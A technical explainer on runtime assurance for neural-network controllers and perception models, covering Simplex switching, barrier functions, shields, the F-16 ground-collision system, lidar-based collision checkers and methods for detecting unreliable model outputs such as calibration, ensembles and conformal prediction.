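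Several backup controllers can work better than one. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), the decision module identifies which backups could recover the system under current conditions and chooses the one expected to do so fastest, so that the advanced controller can resume control sooner.

### Small corrections

Switching controllers is abrupt. A car that follows the braking rule drives normally until the gap is 36 metres and then brakes as hard as it can. A control barrier function allows a gentler response. It is a formula h that is positive inside the recoverable set and zero at its edge, and the filter built on it limits how quickly h may shrink:

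dh/dt ≥ −γh

The designer chooses the constant γ. Far from the edge, h is large and the limit hardly matters. Near the edge, h is allowed to shrink only slowly, and at the edge it is not allowed to shrink at all. Among the commands that satisfy this condition, the filter picks the one closest to the one the advanced controller proposed. According to *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), engineers often solve this as a quadratic program, a standard kind of optimisation problem.

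For the car, h can be the spare distance, which is the gap minus the stopping distance v²/12. The condition then turns into a cap on the acceleration a:

a ≤ −6 + 6γh/v

With γ = 1 per second and a speed of 20 m/s, the filter allows any command from the network when the gap is 63 metres. At 53 metres it no longer allows acceleration, at 43 metres it requires braking at 3 m/s² or harder, and at 33 metres it requires full braking. The passengers get a smooth stop, but the filter starts to interfere much earlier than the switching rule did. With a larger γ, it interferes later and more sharply.

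Mehmood and colleagues note that this method's optimisation problem may at some moment have no solution, or the solver may fail to find a good one, leaving the filter with nothing safe to apply. Black-Box Simplex would still have its stored plan. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) also moves away from filtering at the edge. It certifies a recovery manoeuvre and then chooses when to start it, based on how recoverable the state is, how much better the manoeuvre would be than continuing, and how abrupt the handover would be.

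### Shields

A shield does a similar job for systems that choose from a list of actions, such as "change lane", "speed up" and "slow down". Software builds the shield from written safety rules. *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues, 2019) describes how the shield corrects a wrong output immediately, changes as little as it can and returns control as soon as possible.

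Earlier shields guaranteed recovery within a fixed number of steps, however badly the system behaved. Humphrey and colleagues found that no such shield existed for a mission-planning task with unmanned aircraft. When a fixed guarantee is impossible, their shield works with the system to recover as soon as it can, and it can handle further errors during the recovery.

Shields are especially useful in reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error. Hobbs and colleagues describe using shields during training to block dangerous actions before the network takes them. This lets a robot practise on real hardware without wrecking it. However, the network may never learn to avoid the blocked actions, so removing the shield after training would be risky.

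### Trials on a pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues built Simplex systems around neural networks on two real machines. In both, the network and the safety functions ran on separate parts of the computer, and software isolated them so that a crash or delay on the network's side could not affect the safety functions.

The first machine was a rod that a motorised arm had to keep balanced upright. A network with 769 parameters controlled the arm, and the backup was a simple linear controller. The monitor used the angles and speeds of the rod and arm to calculate a number that was 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable set. The backup took over when this number rose above 1, and the network resumed only when the number fell below 0.1. This gap stopped the system from flipping rapidly between controllers. In the published test, a strong push led the network to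 drive the rod towards instability. The monitor switched to the backup, which restored the balance.

The monitor never took more than 0.4 millionths of a second to calculate the number in 10,000 measurements. Sending the state to the network and getting a command back took up to 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available. The monitor also switched to the backup when the network's answer was late, which matters with so little margin.

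The switching rule requires predicting the rod's next state, but the monitor tested only the present one, so a bad command could in principle have carried the rod beyond recovery between two checks. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this. They skipped the prediction because time was short and their estimate of the recoverable set was cautious, and the problem never occurred in their tests. Omitting the prediction is reasonable for a pendulum in a laboratory, but the induction proof doesn't work without it.

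The second machine was a wheeled rover that drove itself along a 20-metre laboratory course with two turns. Its safety monitor used only a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, and ignored the camera. As an obstacle came closer, the monitor limited the speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally ordered a stop that a person had to acknowledge before the network could drive again. The researchers tested it in three ways:

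- They ordered the rover to drive at a wall at nearly its top speed of 3 m/s. The limits slowed it in time.
- They threw a cardboard box in front of it. The monitor ordered a stop within 100 milliseconds, the time between lidar readings.
- They doubled the network's speed commands. The rover weaved between the walls, and the monitor had to slow it several times, but it finished without a collision or an emergency stop.

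The sideways limits were less cautious than the forward ones, because the corridor was only about two metres wide and stricter limits would have stopped the rover constantly. The looser limits were adequate at the network's normal top speed of 1 m/s. Nesti and colleagues saw no false alarms or missed obstacles. This shows that the mechanism works on real hardware, but they describe individual runs, which are not enough to estimate how often it would fail.

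### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The system with the longest operating record, the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), guards a human pilot. It stops fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. Jet Fabara of the Air Force's 412th Test Wing reports that 34 American F-16s crashed this way between 1992 and 2004, killing 24 people. Pilots typically crash this way because they pass out in a hard turn, lose track of which way is up or concentrate too much on a target.

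The decision module predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with the ground ahead. It relies on GPS and a digital terrain database, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). If a crash is imminent, the system acts only at the last moment, rolling the wings level and pulling up at five times the force of gravity (Lockheed Martin, *Auto GCAS*). Acting this late avoids interfering with pilots who are flying low on purpose. Pilots can also override the system.

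Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor shouted "two recover" over the radio three times. The system took over at about the third call and levelled the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

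Before the system entered service in 2014, testers made 103 flights with 1,670 automatic pull-ups and recorded no failures, according to the Air Force's Air Combat Command. If the tests resembled real emergencies, the same calculation as for failure-free hours gives 95% confidence that the system fails in no more than about one in 560 pull-ups.

A backup with a failure rate of one in 560, far above one in a billion, can still make crashes rare because it has to work only when the main controller has already failed. If a pilot needed rescuing once in 100,000 flight hours and the backup failed once in 560 attempts, there would be one crash in 56 million flight hours. Testers can demonstrate both rates in a reasonable time, which is a large part of the appeal of runtime assurance. Multiplying the rates is valid only if the backup is no more likely to fail in real emergencies than in the tests.

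In December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division said that the ground collision avoidance system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports these figures and Israel's decision to install the system. Lockheed Martin's page gives the same total but still refers to 2020 as the future, so the count may be out of date. The US Navy will also fit the system to its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week (2026).

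A count of saves doesn't include crashes that the system failed to prevent, and it gives no rate per flight hour. Still, these pilots would very probably have died without the system, and the record is good evidence that an automatic override can work for years in ordinary service. It is weaker evidence about neural networks in traffic, where a car can meet obstacles that are on no map, such as a truck that broke down five minutes ago. The F-16 system avoids the ground, which doesn't move and which surveyors have mapped, and engineers know very precisely how the plane responds to its controls.

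### What the proof assumes

The induction proof holds for a model of the system, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that its guarantees become invalid when the real system differs significantly from the model. If the engineers assumed dry-road braking of 6 m/s² but the wet road allows only 3, the decision module brakes at 36 metres, as designed, and the car hits the truck at about 49 km/h. The remedy is to assume the weakest braking possible in the car's operational design domain, the stated conditions in which it is meant to work. That nearly doubles the threshold, to 70 metres.

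Some machines are too complicated for anyone to calculate their recoverable set. For a two-legged robot, *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) trained a network to estimate whether the robot could still regain its balance. In simulated walking, the monitor raised no false alarms when the robot walked undisturbed or received only gentle pushes, and the robot failed less often with the monitor than without it. But the decision module is now a learned model too, so the proof no longer applies.

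The module also needs access to the true state. The pendulum had encoders that read its angles directly. In the car, a module that relies on the camera network inherits the network's mistakes, which designs such as Perception Simplex are meant to address.

The proof also assumes that a safe action exists. A car can usually pull over and a drone can land, but a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so the simulated F-16s used circling as their backup. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* also requires the backup to have more control authority than the controller it replaces, because otherwise it can't undo what that controller did. In the driving system described in *AutoAgent0* (2026), a recovery manoeuvre must pass a safety check before the car follows it. If no manoeuvre passes, the car brakes, which is probably the best choice left but doesn't come with the same assurance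 of safety.

Finally, the switch has to come in time. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) points out that computers can't evaluate safety conditions continuously, so designers must budget for slightly old information. In the braking example, checking every 0.5 seconds instead of every 0.1 added 11 metres.

Late alarms are a serious problem for robots controlled by vision-language-action models. *RESCUE* (2026) examined 66 failed runs of one such model, OpenVLA-OFT, on a benchmark of manipulation tasks, and tested whether the robot could still have succeeded from saved points in each run. The robot could have recovered in only 14 runs by simply continuing, but in 33 with a scripted recovery action. The scripted action also moved the last chance to act from a median of step 44 to step 64, out of 220. The monitors' alarms often came after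 that point. The recoverable set therefore depends on the fallback, and improving the fallback can help as much as improving the alarm. But neither method could save 32 of the runs from any point tested, so this fallback was too weak to guarantee much.

### Too much caution

Every margin in the braking table makes the car safer but more annoying to use. A car that always assumes a wet road, slow brakes and an unreliable speedometer will brake for trucks it could easily have steered around, and its owner may switch the system off. *Towards Safe World Models* asks developers to report false alarms, delays and task success alongside safety margins. That seems like a minimum, because a car that hardly moves would also have a low collision rate.

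Better models can make a system less cautious by allowing smaller margins, while faster recovery reduces the performance lost to caution. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) designs a group of backup controllers that must bring the system back within a fixed deadline. At each step, the system uses the backup that most reduces an energy-like measure of its distance from the target. This may not give the fastest recovery overall, but the paper proves that it keeps the system safe and meets the deadline. The method covers linear systems, so it suits a pendulum near its balance point better than a car in traffic.

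### Safe commands that fail the mission

A Simplex system can work as designed while the vehicle drives to the wrong place. Tsai and Hariri (2026) studied this problem in a driving simulator in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*. They gave a car a list of checkpoints to visit, zones to avoid and a limited fuel budget. They then inserted faulty commands that need not cause a crash, such as one to skip a checkpoint.

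Each method was run 108 times. A Simplex monitor that looked only at driving safety detected none of the mission faults, and the car completed 44% of its missions, the same as with no monitor. The paper's own monitor predicted several steps ahead whether the car could still finish the mission, and replaced commands that would prevent it from finishing. This raised the success rate to 73% and cut the rate of forbidden-zone violations from 31% to 15%.

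The comparison is a little unfair to Simplex, which had no information about the mission. The new monitor also had the advantage of checking for exactly the kinds of fault its designers had inserted, and more than a quarter of the missions still failed. But the result does show that the usual notion of safety is incomplete. For an ambulance, failing to reach the hospital can be as deadly as a collision, and a monitor can prevent that only if its rules include the destination.

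## What can check a perception model?

A braking rule can't protect a car from a truck that the perception model missed if the rule gets its distances from that model. The checker needs its own measurement of the road, from a program that doesn't share the model's faults. That program also needs to be simple enough for engineers to analyse, or it will be a second unverified perception system.

A simpler program is possible because avoiding a collision takes much less information than driving. The car has to tell a broken-down truck from a bus that is about to pull away before it can decide whether to wait or overtake, but it only needs the distance to something solid in its lane to avoid hitting either.

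### Checking only that something is there

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a checker built on this idea. The paper starts with four fatal crashes of cars under automated control, using investigators' published reports. In three of them, the software did not detect a truck, a semi-trailer or a crash cushion in the car's path. In the fourth, it kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring the person. Better classification might have helped the pedestrian, but in all four cases, knowing that something solid was in the way would have been enough reason to brake.

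One design keeps the ordinary driving software, including its neural networks, in charge of the car. A safety layer runs alongside it, using a lidar and Depth Clustering, a conventional algorithm with no learned parts.

1. The lidar algorithm lists every obstacle it finds.
2. The safety layer compares this list with the neural network's list.
3. For any obstacle the network has missed, it calculates whether the car and the obstacle could be in the same place within the time the car needs to stop.
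4. If they could, it brakes. Otherwise the driving software stays in control.

The lidar algorithm doesn't classify objects. Bansal and colleagues justify this by noting that a car avoids collisions by staying out of all occupied space, whatever occupies it. The algorithm can also ignore a car hidden behind a wall, provided it detects the wall. If it underestimates the distance to a truck, the car brakes early, but if it overestimates the distance, the car may hit the truck, so engineers need a strict limit only on overestimates.

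The safety layer deals only with obstacles that the network misses. If a deer jumps into the road and the network fails to detect it, the safety layer brakes. It releases the brakes as soon as the network detects the deer, even if the car then hits it. Hitting the deer may be better than swerving into another car, and the safety layer cannot judge that. A car would therefore still need another safeguard against bad decisions about obstacles that the network has detected.

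### How low an obstacle the lidar can detect

A roof-mounted lidar sends out laser beams in a vertical stack. On a flat road, neighbouring beams land along a nearly horizontal line. When a beam hits the back of a truck, the line from the previous point to that one turns sharply upwards. Depth Clustering marks a point as an obstacle if the slope changes by more than a threshold, which Bansal and colleagues set at 10 degrees.

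This works for almost any object at short range, but the beams spread out with distance. Two beams one degree apart are 35 cm apart vertically at 20 metres and 70 cm at 40 metres, so a low object can fit between them. The algorithm always detects an upright obstacle if two beams hit it, but if only one does, the algorithm detects it only if the slope passes the threshold.

From this geometry Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, derived what they call a detectability model. In its simplest form, the algorithm always detects an obstacle of height y at distance x if

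y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. The real boundary is jagged because there are only so many beams, and the straight line is a cautious limit drawn above it. There are further versions for sloping surfaces, hills, measurement noise and obstacles with a gap underneath.

A formula can give the distance at which a lidar is certain to detect an object of a given height, but no one can write such a formula for a camera network. The lidar formula links a safety rule to a driving speed. If regulators required cars to avoid everything taller than 10 cm, engineers could calculate the distance at which the lidar is certain to detect a 10 cm object, and then the highest speed from which the car can stop within that distance.

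The formula holds only if every beam that hits something solid produces a usable return, which fog, smoke, rain and very shiny, dark or transparent surfaces can prevent. The obstacle must also be wide enough for a beam to hit it, about 17 cm at 75 metres with the lidar on Waymo's cars. Finally, at least one beam must hit the road in front of the obstacle. The first beam from the Waymo car's roof lidar reaches the road 6.7 metres away, so smaller lidars lower down would have to cover anything closer.

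Another limitation is that the proof covers only the step that separates obstacles from the road, not the later steps that remove noise and group points into objects. The tested system uses those later steps, and an error in them could discard an obstacle that the verified step had found.

### From detection distance to a speed limit

Let D be the distance available for stopping, L the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration. By the same calculation as for the braking rule, a car travelling at speed v can just stop in time if

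D = vL + v²/(2a)

Solving for v gives the highest safe speed:

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

The paper's printed version puts the final aL under the square root, which must be a misprint because the formula would then subtract a speed from a squared speed.

For their simulations, Bansal and colleagues assumed braking at 7.5 m/s², a delay of 0.01 seconds and an obstacle 0.75 metres high, about the height of a saloon car's rear end. Their limit of 17.71 m/s (64 km/h) corresponds to a stopping distance of about 21 metres. The delay is optimistic because it is close to the average time the safety layer took to compute its answer. The slowest runs of the layer's two parts add up to 0.048 seconds, and none of these times include waiting for the next lidar scan. The table applies the formula to other assumptions.

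| Assumption changed | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| None | 64 km/h |
| Delay of 0.048 s, the slowest computing time | 63 km/h |
| Delay of 0.5 s, including scans and brakes | 52 km/h |
| Haze cuts the lidar's range from 100 m to 10 m | 44 km/h |
| A wet road cuts the braking to 3 m/s² | 40 km/h |
| A better lidar detects the obstacle from 75 m | 120 km/h |

The road surface and the sensor therefore matter much more than the optimistic computing time, which has little effect. The haze figure comes from the paper's rule of thumb that haze reduces a lidar's range tenfold and dense fog reduces it a hundredfold. In dense fog, the simulated lidar would have a range of one metre. It sits 2.3 metres above the road, so its beams wouldn't reach the ground and there would be no guarantee.

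### Tests on recorded and simulated roads

Bansal and colleagues tested the lidar algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes chosen at random from Waymo's published recordings. People had labelled 98,224 obstacles in these scenes, of which 7,565 posed a risk of collision and were far enough away for the roof lidar to measure. An obstacle counted as detected if the algorithm covered at least 75% of it and overestimated its distance by no more than 10 cm plus 5%.

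An automatic comparison passed 7,402 obstacles and flagged 163 as possible misses. The researchers inspected these 163 by hand and concluded that none were real misses. They attributed 153 to labels that were larger than the object or in the wrong place. In the other 10, the algorithm had split one vehicle into two boxes.

This is a good result, but weaker than "none in 7,565" sounds. The count includes the same vehicles repeatedly in successive frames (all ten split boxes belonged to one vehicle), so there were far fewer independent tests. The system's own designers explained away the 163 candidates. If an outside team repeated the inspection on rainy scenes, it would add a lot of useful evidence.

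The simulations tested the whole design. A car approached a stationary vehicle at one of eight speeds from one of ten distances, and the team ran each combination ten times in each of three set-ups, for a total of 2,400 runs. In the first set-up, the driving software worked normally without the safety layer. In the second, the car braked fully from the start, which represented the best possible response. Only the third set-up, with 800 runs, tested whether the safety layer would step in when the team deleted the obstacle from the network's output.

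Below the 17.71 m/s limit, those runs ended the same way as with immediate full braking. Some collisions were unavoidable in either set-up, because a car at 15 m/s needs 15 metres to stop and in some runs it had only 10. Above the limit, the safety layer had more collisions than immediate braking, as the formula predicts. However, only three of the eight speeds were below the limit, and every run used the same simple scene.

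The safety layer also sometimes slowed the car because the lidar algorithm reported obstacles that weren't there. In the published example, these false alarms were brief and reduced its speed only slightly.

### Obstacles that move

The guarantee covers obstacles that stand still or move away from the car, but not a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars. The only response available is braking to a stop.

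Pan, Nenchev and colleagues (2026), in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety*, show how much harder moving obstacles are to handle. Their brake monitor, designed for speeds up to about 30 km/h, has its own low-mounted lidar and runs on inexpensive hardware. It takes only the planned path from the main system and uses it to work out the strip of road the car's body will sweep over.

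The shape of that strip matters in bends. The team simulated a cylinder at the outer edge of the car's path, at various speeds and turning radii. With a parallelogram-shaped strip, the check eventually detected the cylinder in every trial, but so late that the car still hit it in 36% of them. With a strip that followed the corners of the car round the bend, the car never hit the cylinder. A 100% detection rate can therefore be misleading unless the evaluation also measures how early the detections came.

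The monitor must then decide whether to brake for a moving object. The team simulated 200,000 encounters of each kind, with random measurement errors, and the results differed sharply.

| | Car ahead brakes | Small target crosses the path |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidable collisions | 140,292 | 34,663 |
| Monitor gave no brake command | 75 (0.05%) | 8,387 (24.2%) |
| False alarms in harmless encounters | 4 of 18 | 799 of 71,497 (1.1%) |

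Crossings are difficult because a single scan shows where an object is but not where it is going. To estimate its movement, the monitor needs several scans, a tenth of a second apart. To keep one noisy reading from stopping the car, it also waits for a danger to persist over consecutive scans before braking, unless the object is already very close and blocks enough of the path. By then a pedestrian may be directly in front of the car. In the crossing trials, the average brake command came 0.35 seconds before impact, and the simulated brakes took 0.2 seconds to take effect. The monitor issued a brake command in 75.8% of crossings, but that figure is therefore not the share of collisions avoided.

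Pan and colleagues accept that the monitor misses one crossing in four because they expect the main system to handle most crossings, and they tuned the monitor to avoid needless emergency stops. That is reasonable for a last resort. But if the main system's camera network has missed a pedestrian, a backup with that miss rate is far from a guarantee.

### When the checker may use a learned model

A purely geometric checker also brakes too often. Perception Simplex has no information about lanes, so it may stop for a vehicle parked safely beside the road. The driving software usually gets lane information from a learned model, but traditionally a safety layer must not rely on anything unverified.

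Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, propose an exception. They diagram the car's software, with arrows showing which functions depend on which, and ask where a learned function sits relative to the obstacle detector that the safety layer checks.

- An independent function has no path of arrows to or from the obstacle detector. The safety layer may use its output. Lane detection is the main example.
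- An upstream function feeds the obstacle detector, as a program that cleans up the sensor data might. The safety layer may not use it, because one fault there could blind both the detector and the checker.
- A downstream function, such as the planner, uses the detector's output. Feeding it back to the safety layer would create a loop, which the proof doesn't cover, so the design excludes it.

The theorem is that if the obstacle detector fails while lane detection works, the car stays as safe as it was under Perception Simplex. The proof also requires that the check on proposed actions is sound, the sensors work, obstacles are stationary, and the car starts in a state from which it can always stop.

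If both functions fail, the new design is riskier than the old one. Let p be the chance that a lane fault by itself leads to an unsafe command, q the same chance for an obstacle fault, and r the chance that a lane fault misleads the safety layer. With both faults present, the chance of an unsafe command is:

- p with Perception Simplex
- p + qr(1 − p) with Synergistic Simplex
- p + q(1 − p) with no safety layer

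If all three chances were one half, these would be 50%, 62.5% and 75%. In the car, this could happen if the network missed the truck and the lane detector placed the truck in the next lane. Perception Simplex would brake, whereas Synergistic Simplex would only release the accelerator.

Bansal and colleagues reply that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway, and that every Simplex design relies on some component working, such as the brakes. The comparison with brakes is generous, since engineers can test and verify brakes in ways they can't yet apply to a neural network. The two functions are also "independent" only in the sense that neither uses the other's output. Low sun in the camera could still disrupt both at once, and in the tested car a single driving model produced both outputs.

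The car is less overcautious because the safety layer brakes only for missed obstacles in the car's own lane. It releases the accelerator for those in an adjacent lane and ignores the rest. The team tested this in the CARLA driving simulator, with ten runs for each combination.

| | Missed obstacle in the car's lane | Missed obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 collisions | 10 routes completed |
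| Perception Simplex | 10 safe stops | 1 route completed |
| Synergistic Simplex | 10 safe stops | 7 routes completed |

With or without Perception Simplex, the car never hit the obstacle in the next lane, so the extra braking prevented no collisions. The seven routes completed with Perception Simplex took about 15 seconds on average, compared with 10.5 for the learned driver alone.

When the safety layer finds a missed obstacle, it can also send the position to the planner and request a new route, which it checks before the car follows it. If the new route fails the check, the car brakes. The driving model in CARLA couldn't accept such messages, so the team tested this part in another simulator, nuPlan. There, the car got past the obstacle in 29 of 39 runs, succeeding when the planner changed lanes early enough. Nobody has yet run both parts together in one car, and the CARLA tests took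 place in clear daylight on roads without traffic.

At least one company, the driverless taxi operator Zoox, already uses a separate collision checker on public roads. Zoox (2026) describes an extra layer with "its own perception and algorithms" that checks each planned trajectory and can intervene. Zoox's job notice for a *Senior/Staff Software Engineer* describes a collision avoidance system that combines geometric, interpretable algorithms with deep learning, so the checker is not purely classical like Depth Clustering. Zoox's article on its safety case doesn't report how often the layer intervenes or what it misses, and Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) notes that the safety case reflects the company's own method and assumptions, not independent certification.

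### Other sensors, maps and earlier frames

Engineers can also look for contradictions between the perception model and another source of information. The simplest way is to compare two sensors. In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) fitted a Volkswagen ID.3 with one learned model for the camera and another for the lidar, then drove it towards a box with a picture of a car on it. The camera model reported a truck, the lidar model reported no vehicle, and the mismatch triggered an emergency stop.

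Stopping was right because there was a box in the road, but the comparison could not show which model was wrong, since two models that disagree have no majority. Aslam and colleagues therefore designed a fallback that finds objects from their shape without learning, though they have not yet tested the switch to it. The trial was a single staged scene in a car park, so it cannot show how often false alarms would occur. If the two models often disagreed, they could make a car undriveable.

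A more precise comparison uses physics. *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (2026) takes the position, size and heading of a vehicle reported by a model, calculates the radar echo that vehicle should produce, and measures how much the real echo differs. This can expose a reported vehicle that doesn't exist or is in the wrong place. But the check starts from a reported vehicle, so a truck the model missed would not trigger it.

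A perception model can also be checked against known positions. In *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023), an air taxi descends towards a landing pad whose location is on record. If the lidar measures a distance shorter than the distance to the pad, something is on the pad. The method suits a landing pad because the pad should be empty. On a street, a map can give the position of a wall or a kerb, but not of a broken-down truck.

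Comparing reports over time can also expose errors, because solid objects don't vanish. If the network reports a truck at 60 metres and nothing a tenth of a second later, one of the reports is wrong. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) uses the robot's own steering and speed commands to predict what its perception system should report next, under various assumptions about which part has failed. *TRIM* (2026) monitors the internal activity of a lidar network over successive frames for signs that it has missed an object, and did better than an otherwise matched monitor that used one frame at a time. Such a monitor is valuable because the planner otherwise gets no hint that an object has been missed. But its output is only statistical evidence, without anything like the detectability bound.

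The table shows what each kind of check could catch in principle if the camera network made a particular mistake.

| Check | Never reports the truck | Loses the truck briefly | Reports a truck that isn't there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar obstacle check, as in Perception Simplex | Yes | Yes | No |
| Expected radar echo of each reported object | No | No | Yes |
| Map of fixed objects | No | No | No |
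| Comparison of reports over time | No | Yes | Only if it comes and goes |

Perception Simplex deliberately does not check for phantom trucks, since they cause needless braking but no missed obstacle. Needless braking can still be dangerous on a motorway, so it may be worth adding the radar check.

### Signs and signals

None of these checks can determine whether the car is allowed to drive somewhere. A sign beside an open lane could read "Road closed" or "Road works ahead", and the lidar would measure the same distances either way. A checker that uses only those distances must give the same result in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. More beams or a better proof would not change this, because the lidar data does not include the sign's wording.

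In practice, the checker would probably let the car through. The sign stands beside the lane, where the car won't hit it, and the road beyond it may be empty for a hundred metres before a trench. The lidar will detect a solid barrier across the lane, but if workers have put out cones with three-metre gaps instead, the car fits between them, so the path is geometrically clear.

Hand signals are even harder to check. Like pedestrians, they lack a definition, and they would be harder to define. A police officer at the roadside may be stopping traffic or waving it on. A detailed lidar scan might show the position of the officer's arm, but someone would have to write rules that turn arm positions into instructions and also exclude a pedestrian hailing a taxi.

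Collision risk also depends on what an object is. A child and a bollard at the kerb can occupy similar amounts of space, but only the child might run into the road, so a checker that can't distinguish them must either slow down for every bollard or risk hitting some children. It may also make a car brake hard unnecessarily for a drifting plastic bag. Pan and colleagues use geometry instead of recognising such objects, and their monitor has a higher size threshold for objects floating above the road than for those touching it. That should remove some false alarms, but a size threshold can't distinguish a harmless bag from a hanging cable.

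Operators can enter known closures into a map, and a simple rule can then enforce them as boundaries. For an unmapped closure, the car needs a program to read the sign, which in practice means another learned model. The rule in Synergistic Simplex might permit the safety layer to use that model's output, as long as the output doesn't depend on the obstacle detector, but nothing in the design would verify that the model had read the sign correctly. Engineers could add a second sign reader to check the first, but how much this helped would depend on how often both misread the same sign.

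## How can a system tell when its model is unreliable?

Lidar can't check the wording of a road sign, so a car that reads signs with a neural network needs some other warning that the network may be wrong. The warning can come from the driving conditions, the camera image or values the network computes. Each is indirect evidence of an error and can mislead.

### Four signals

A system leaves its operational design domain when a stated condition no longer holds, such as when it starts snowing on a car meant for dry roads. An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the data that engineers used to train or calibrate the model. High uncertainty means that the model doesn't score any one answer clearly above the others. The goal is to detect actual errors, but a moving car doesn't have the correct answers to compare with the model's outputs.

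Each of the four can occur without the others. The examples in the table are for a car meant for dry daytime roads in one city.

| The only signal present | Example |
|---|---|
| Outside the operational design domain | The car crosses the city limits onto an ordinary-looking street and correctly reports a truck |
| Out-of-distribution input | A truck covered in a giant photograph of a beach is unlike anything in the training data, but the network confidently and correctly reports a truck |
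| High uncertainty | A large van, like many in the training data, gets 51% for "van" and 49% for "truck" |
| Actual error | At noon, with an ordinary grey truck ahead, the network confidently reports an empty lane |

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use traffic signs to show where gaps come from. A Chinese sign is outside the design domain of a car built for Europe. The training data may also contain too few examples of a rare European sign, even though it is within that domain. Finally, the network may fail to learn a sign that the data do cover, because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score.

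Unfamiliar inputs make errors more likely. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot that had learned to close a box succeeded 91% of the time under familiar conditions and 41% of the time when the box had an unfamiliar size. But an alarm for every unfamiliar box would have been unnecessary in the 41% of those runs that succeeded, and it would have missed the 9% of runs that failed under familiar conditions.

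### Confidence scores and calibration

A classifier computes a raw score z for each possible answer. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into confidences that add up to 1:

confidence in answer i = e^(zᵢ) / (sum of e^(zⱼ) over all answers j)

If "truck" scores 4 and "shadow" scores 1, the confidences are 95% and 5%. The simplest monitor raises an alarm when the highest confidence falls below a threshold.

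A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 95% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence should be correct. If only 82% are, engineers can divide the model's raw scores by a constant called the temperature, which they choose using labelled examples. A temperature of about 2 would lower the confidence in this example from 95% to 82%.

However, a network's confidence can be perfectly calibrated without helping to identify errors, as when it is 95% confident in every answer and right 95% of the time. Softmax also divides all the confidence among the answers the network has learned, so a network trained on cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane a dog. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 image classifiers with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. On average, the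 confidence-based methods also accepted over 60% of unfamiliar images.

Object detectors assign confidence scores only to the objects they report, so if a detector misses a truck, there is no low score to trigger an alarm.

### Distance in feature space

Another group of methods uses the network's features, the list of numbers it computes just before its answer.

1. Engineers run the training images through the network and record the features.
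2. They calculate the average features for each class and how much the features vary around it.
3. For a new image, the monitor measures the distance from its features to the nearest class average. The usual measure, Mahalanobis distance, gives less weight to differences in directions where features normally vary a lot.
4. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm.

Distance scores can fail because a network learns only the features it needs for its task. Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training hadn't required it to distinguish dogs from cats, so their features overlapped heavily. A random dog picture got a higher distance score than a random familiar picture only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Researchers widely use this measure, called the AUROC, to compare detectors.

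### Ensembles

Engineers can also train several copies of a network from different random starting weights and compare their answers. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) uses five versions of an aircraft-taxiing network this way.

An ensemble of separately trained copies of a model can distinguish an ambiguous input from insufficient training data, which a single confidence score cannot. For example, if all five copies in an ensemble give "truck" and "van" 50% each, the picture is probably ambiguous, and more training data may not help. If three are certain of "truck" and two are certain of "van", the training data did not determine the answer.

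Disagreement among plausible versions of a model measures uncertainty about which known answer is right, so it can be low for something new. Li and colleagues point out that more training data makes these versions agree more, even on unfamiliar inputs. In a small experiment, a related method got worse at detecting unfamiliar images as the training set grew.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to turn a model's scores into a set of answers with a chosen error rate, such as leaving out the right answer at most 5% of the time.

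1. They set aside 99 labelled images that the network has not trained on.
2. They give each image a score of 1 minus the network's confidence in the correct answer, so a high score means the network did badly.
3. They sort the scores and use the 95th smallest as the threshold.
4. For a new image, the system keeps every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.80 and the new image gets 70% for "truck", 25% for "van" and 5% for "shadow", the scores are 0.30, 0.75 and 0.95. The system therefore reports "truck or van".

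The general rule for n examples and an error target α is to take the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 100 × 0.95, or 95. If the new image comes from the same source as the 99 examples, its score for the true answer is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 scores. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, in which case the set includes the right answer. This holds even for a poor network, which will produce larger sets.

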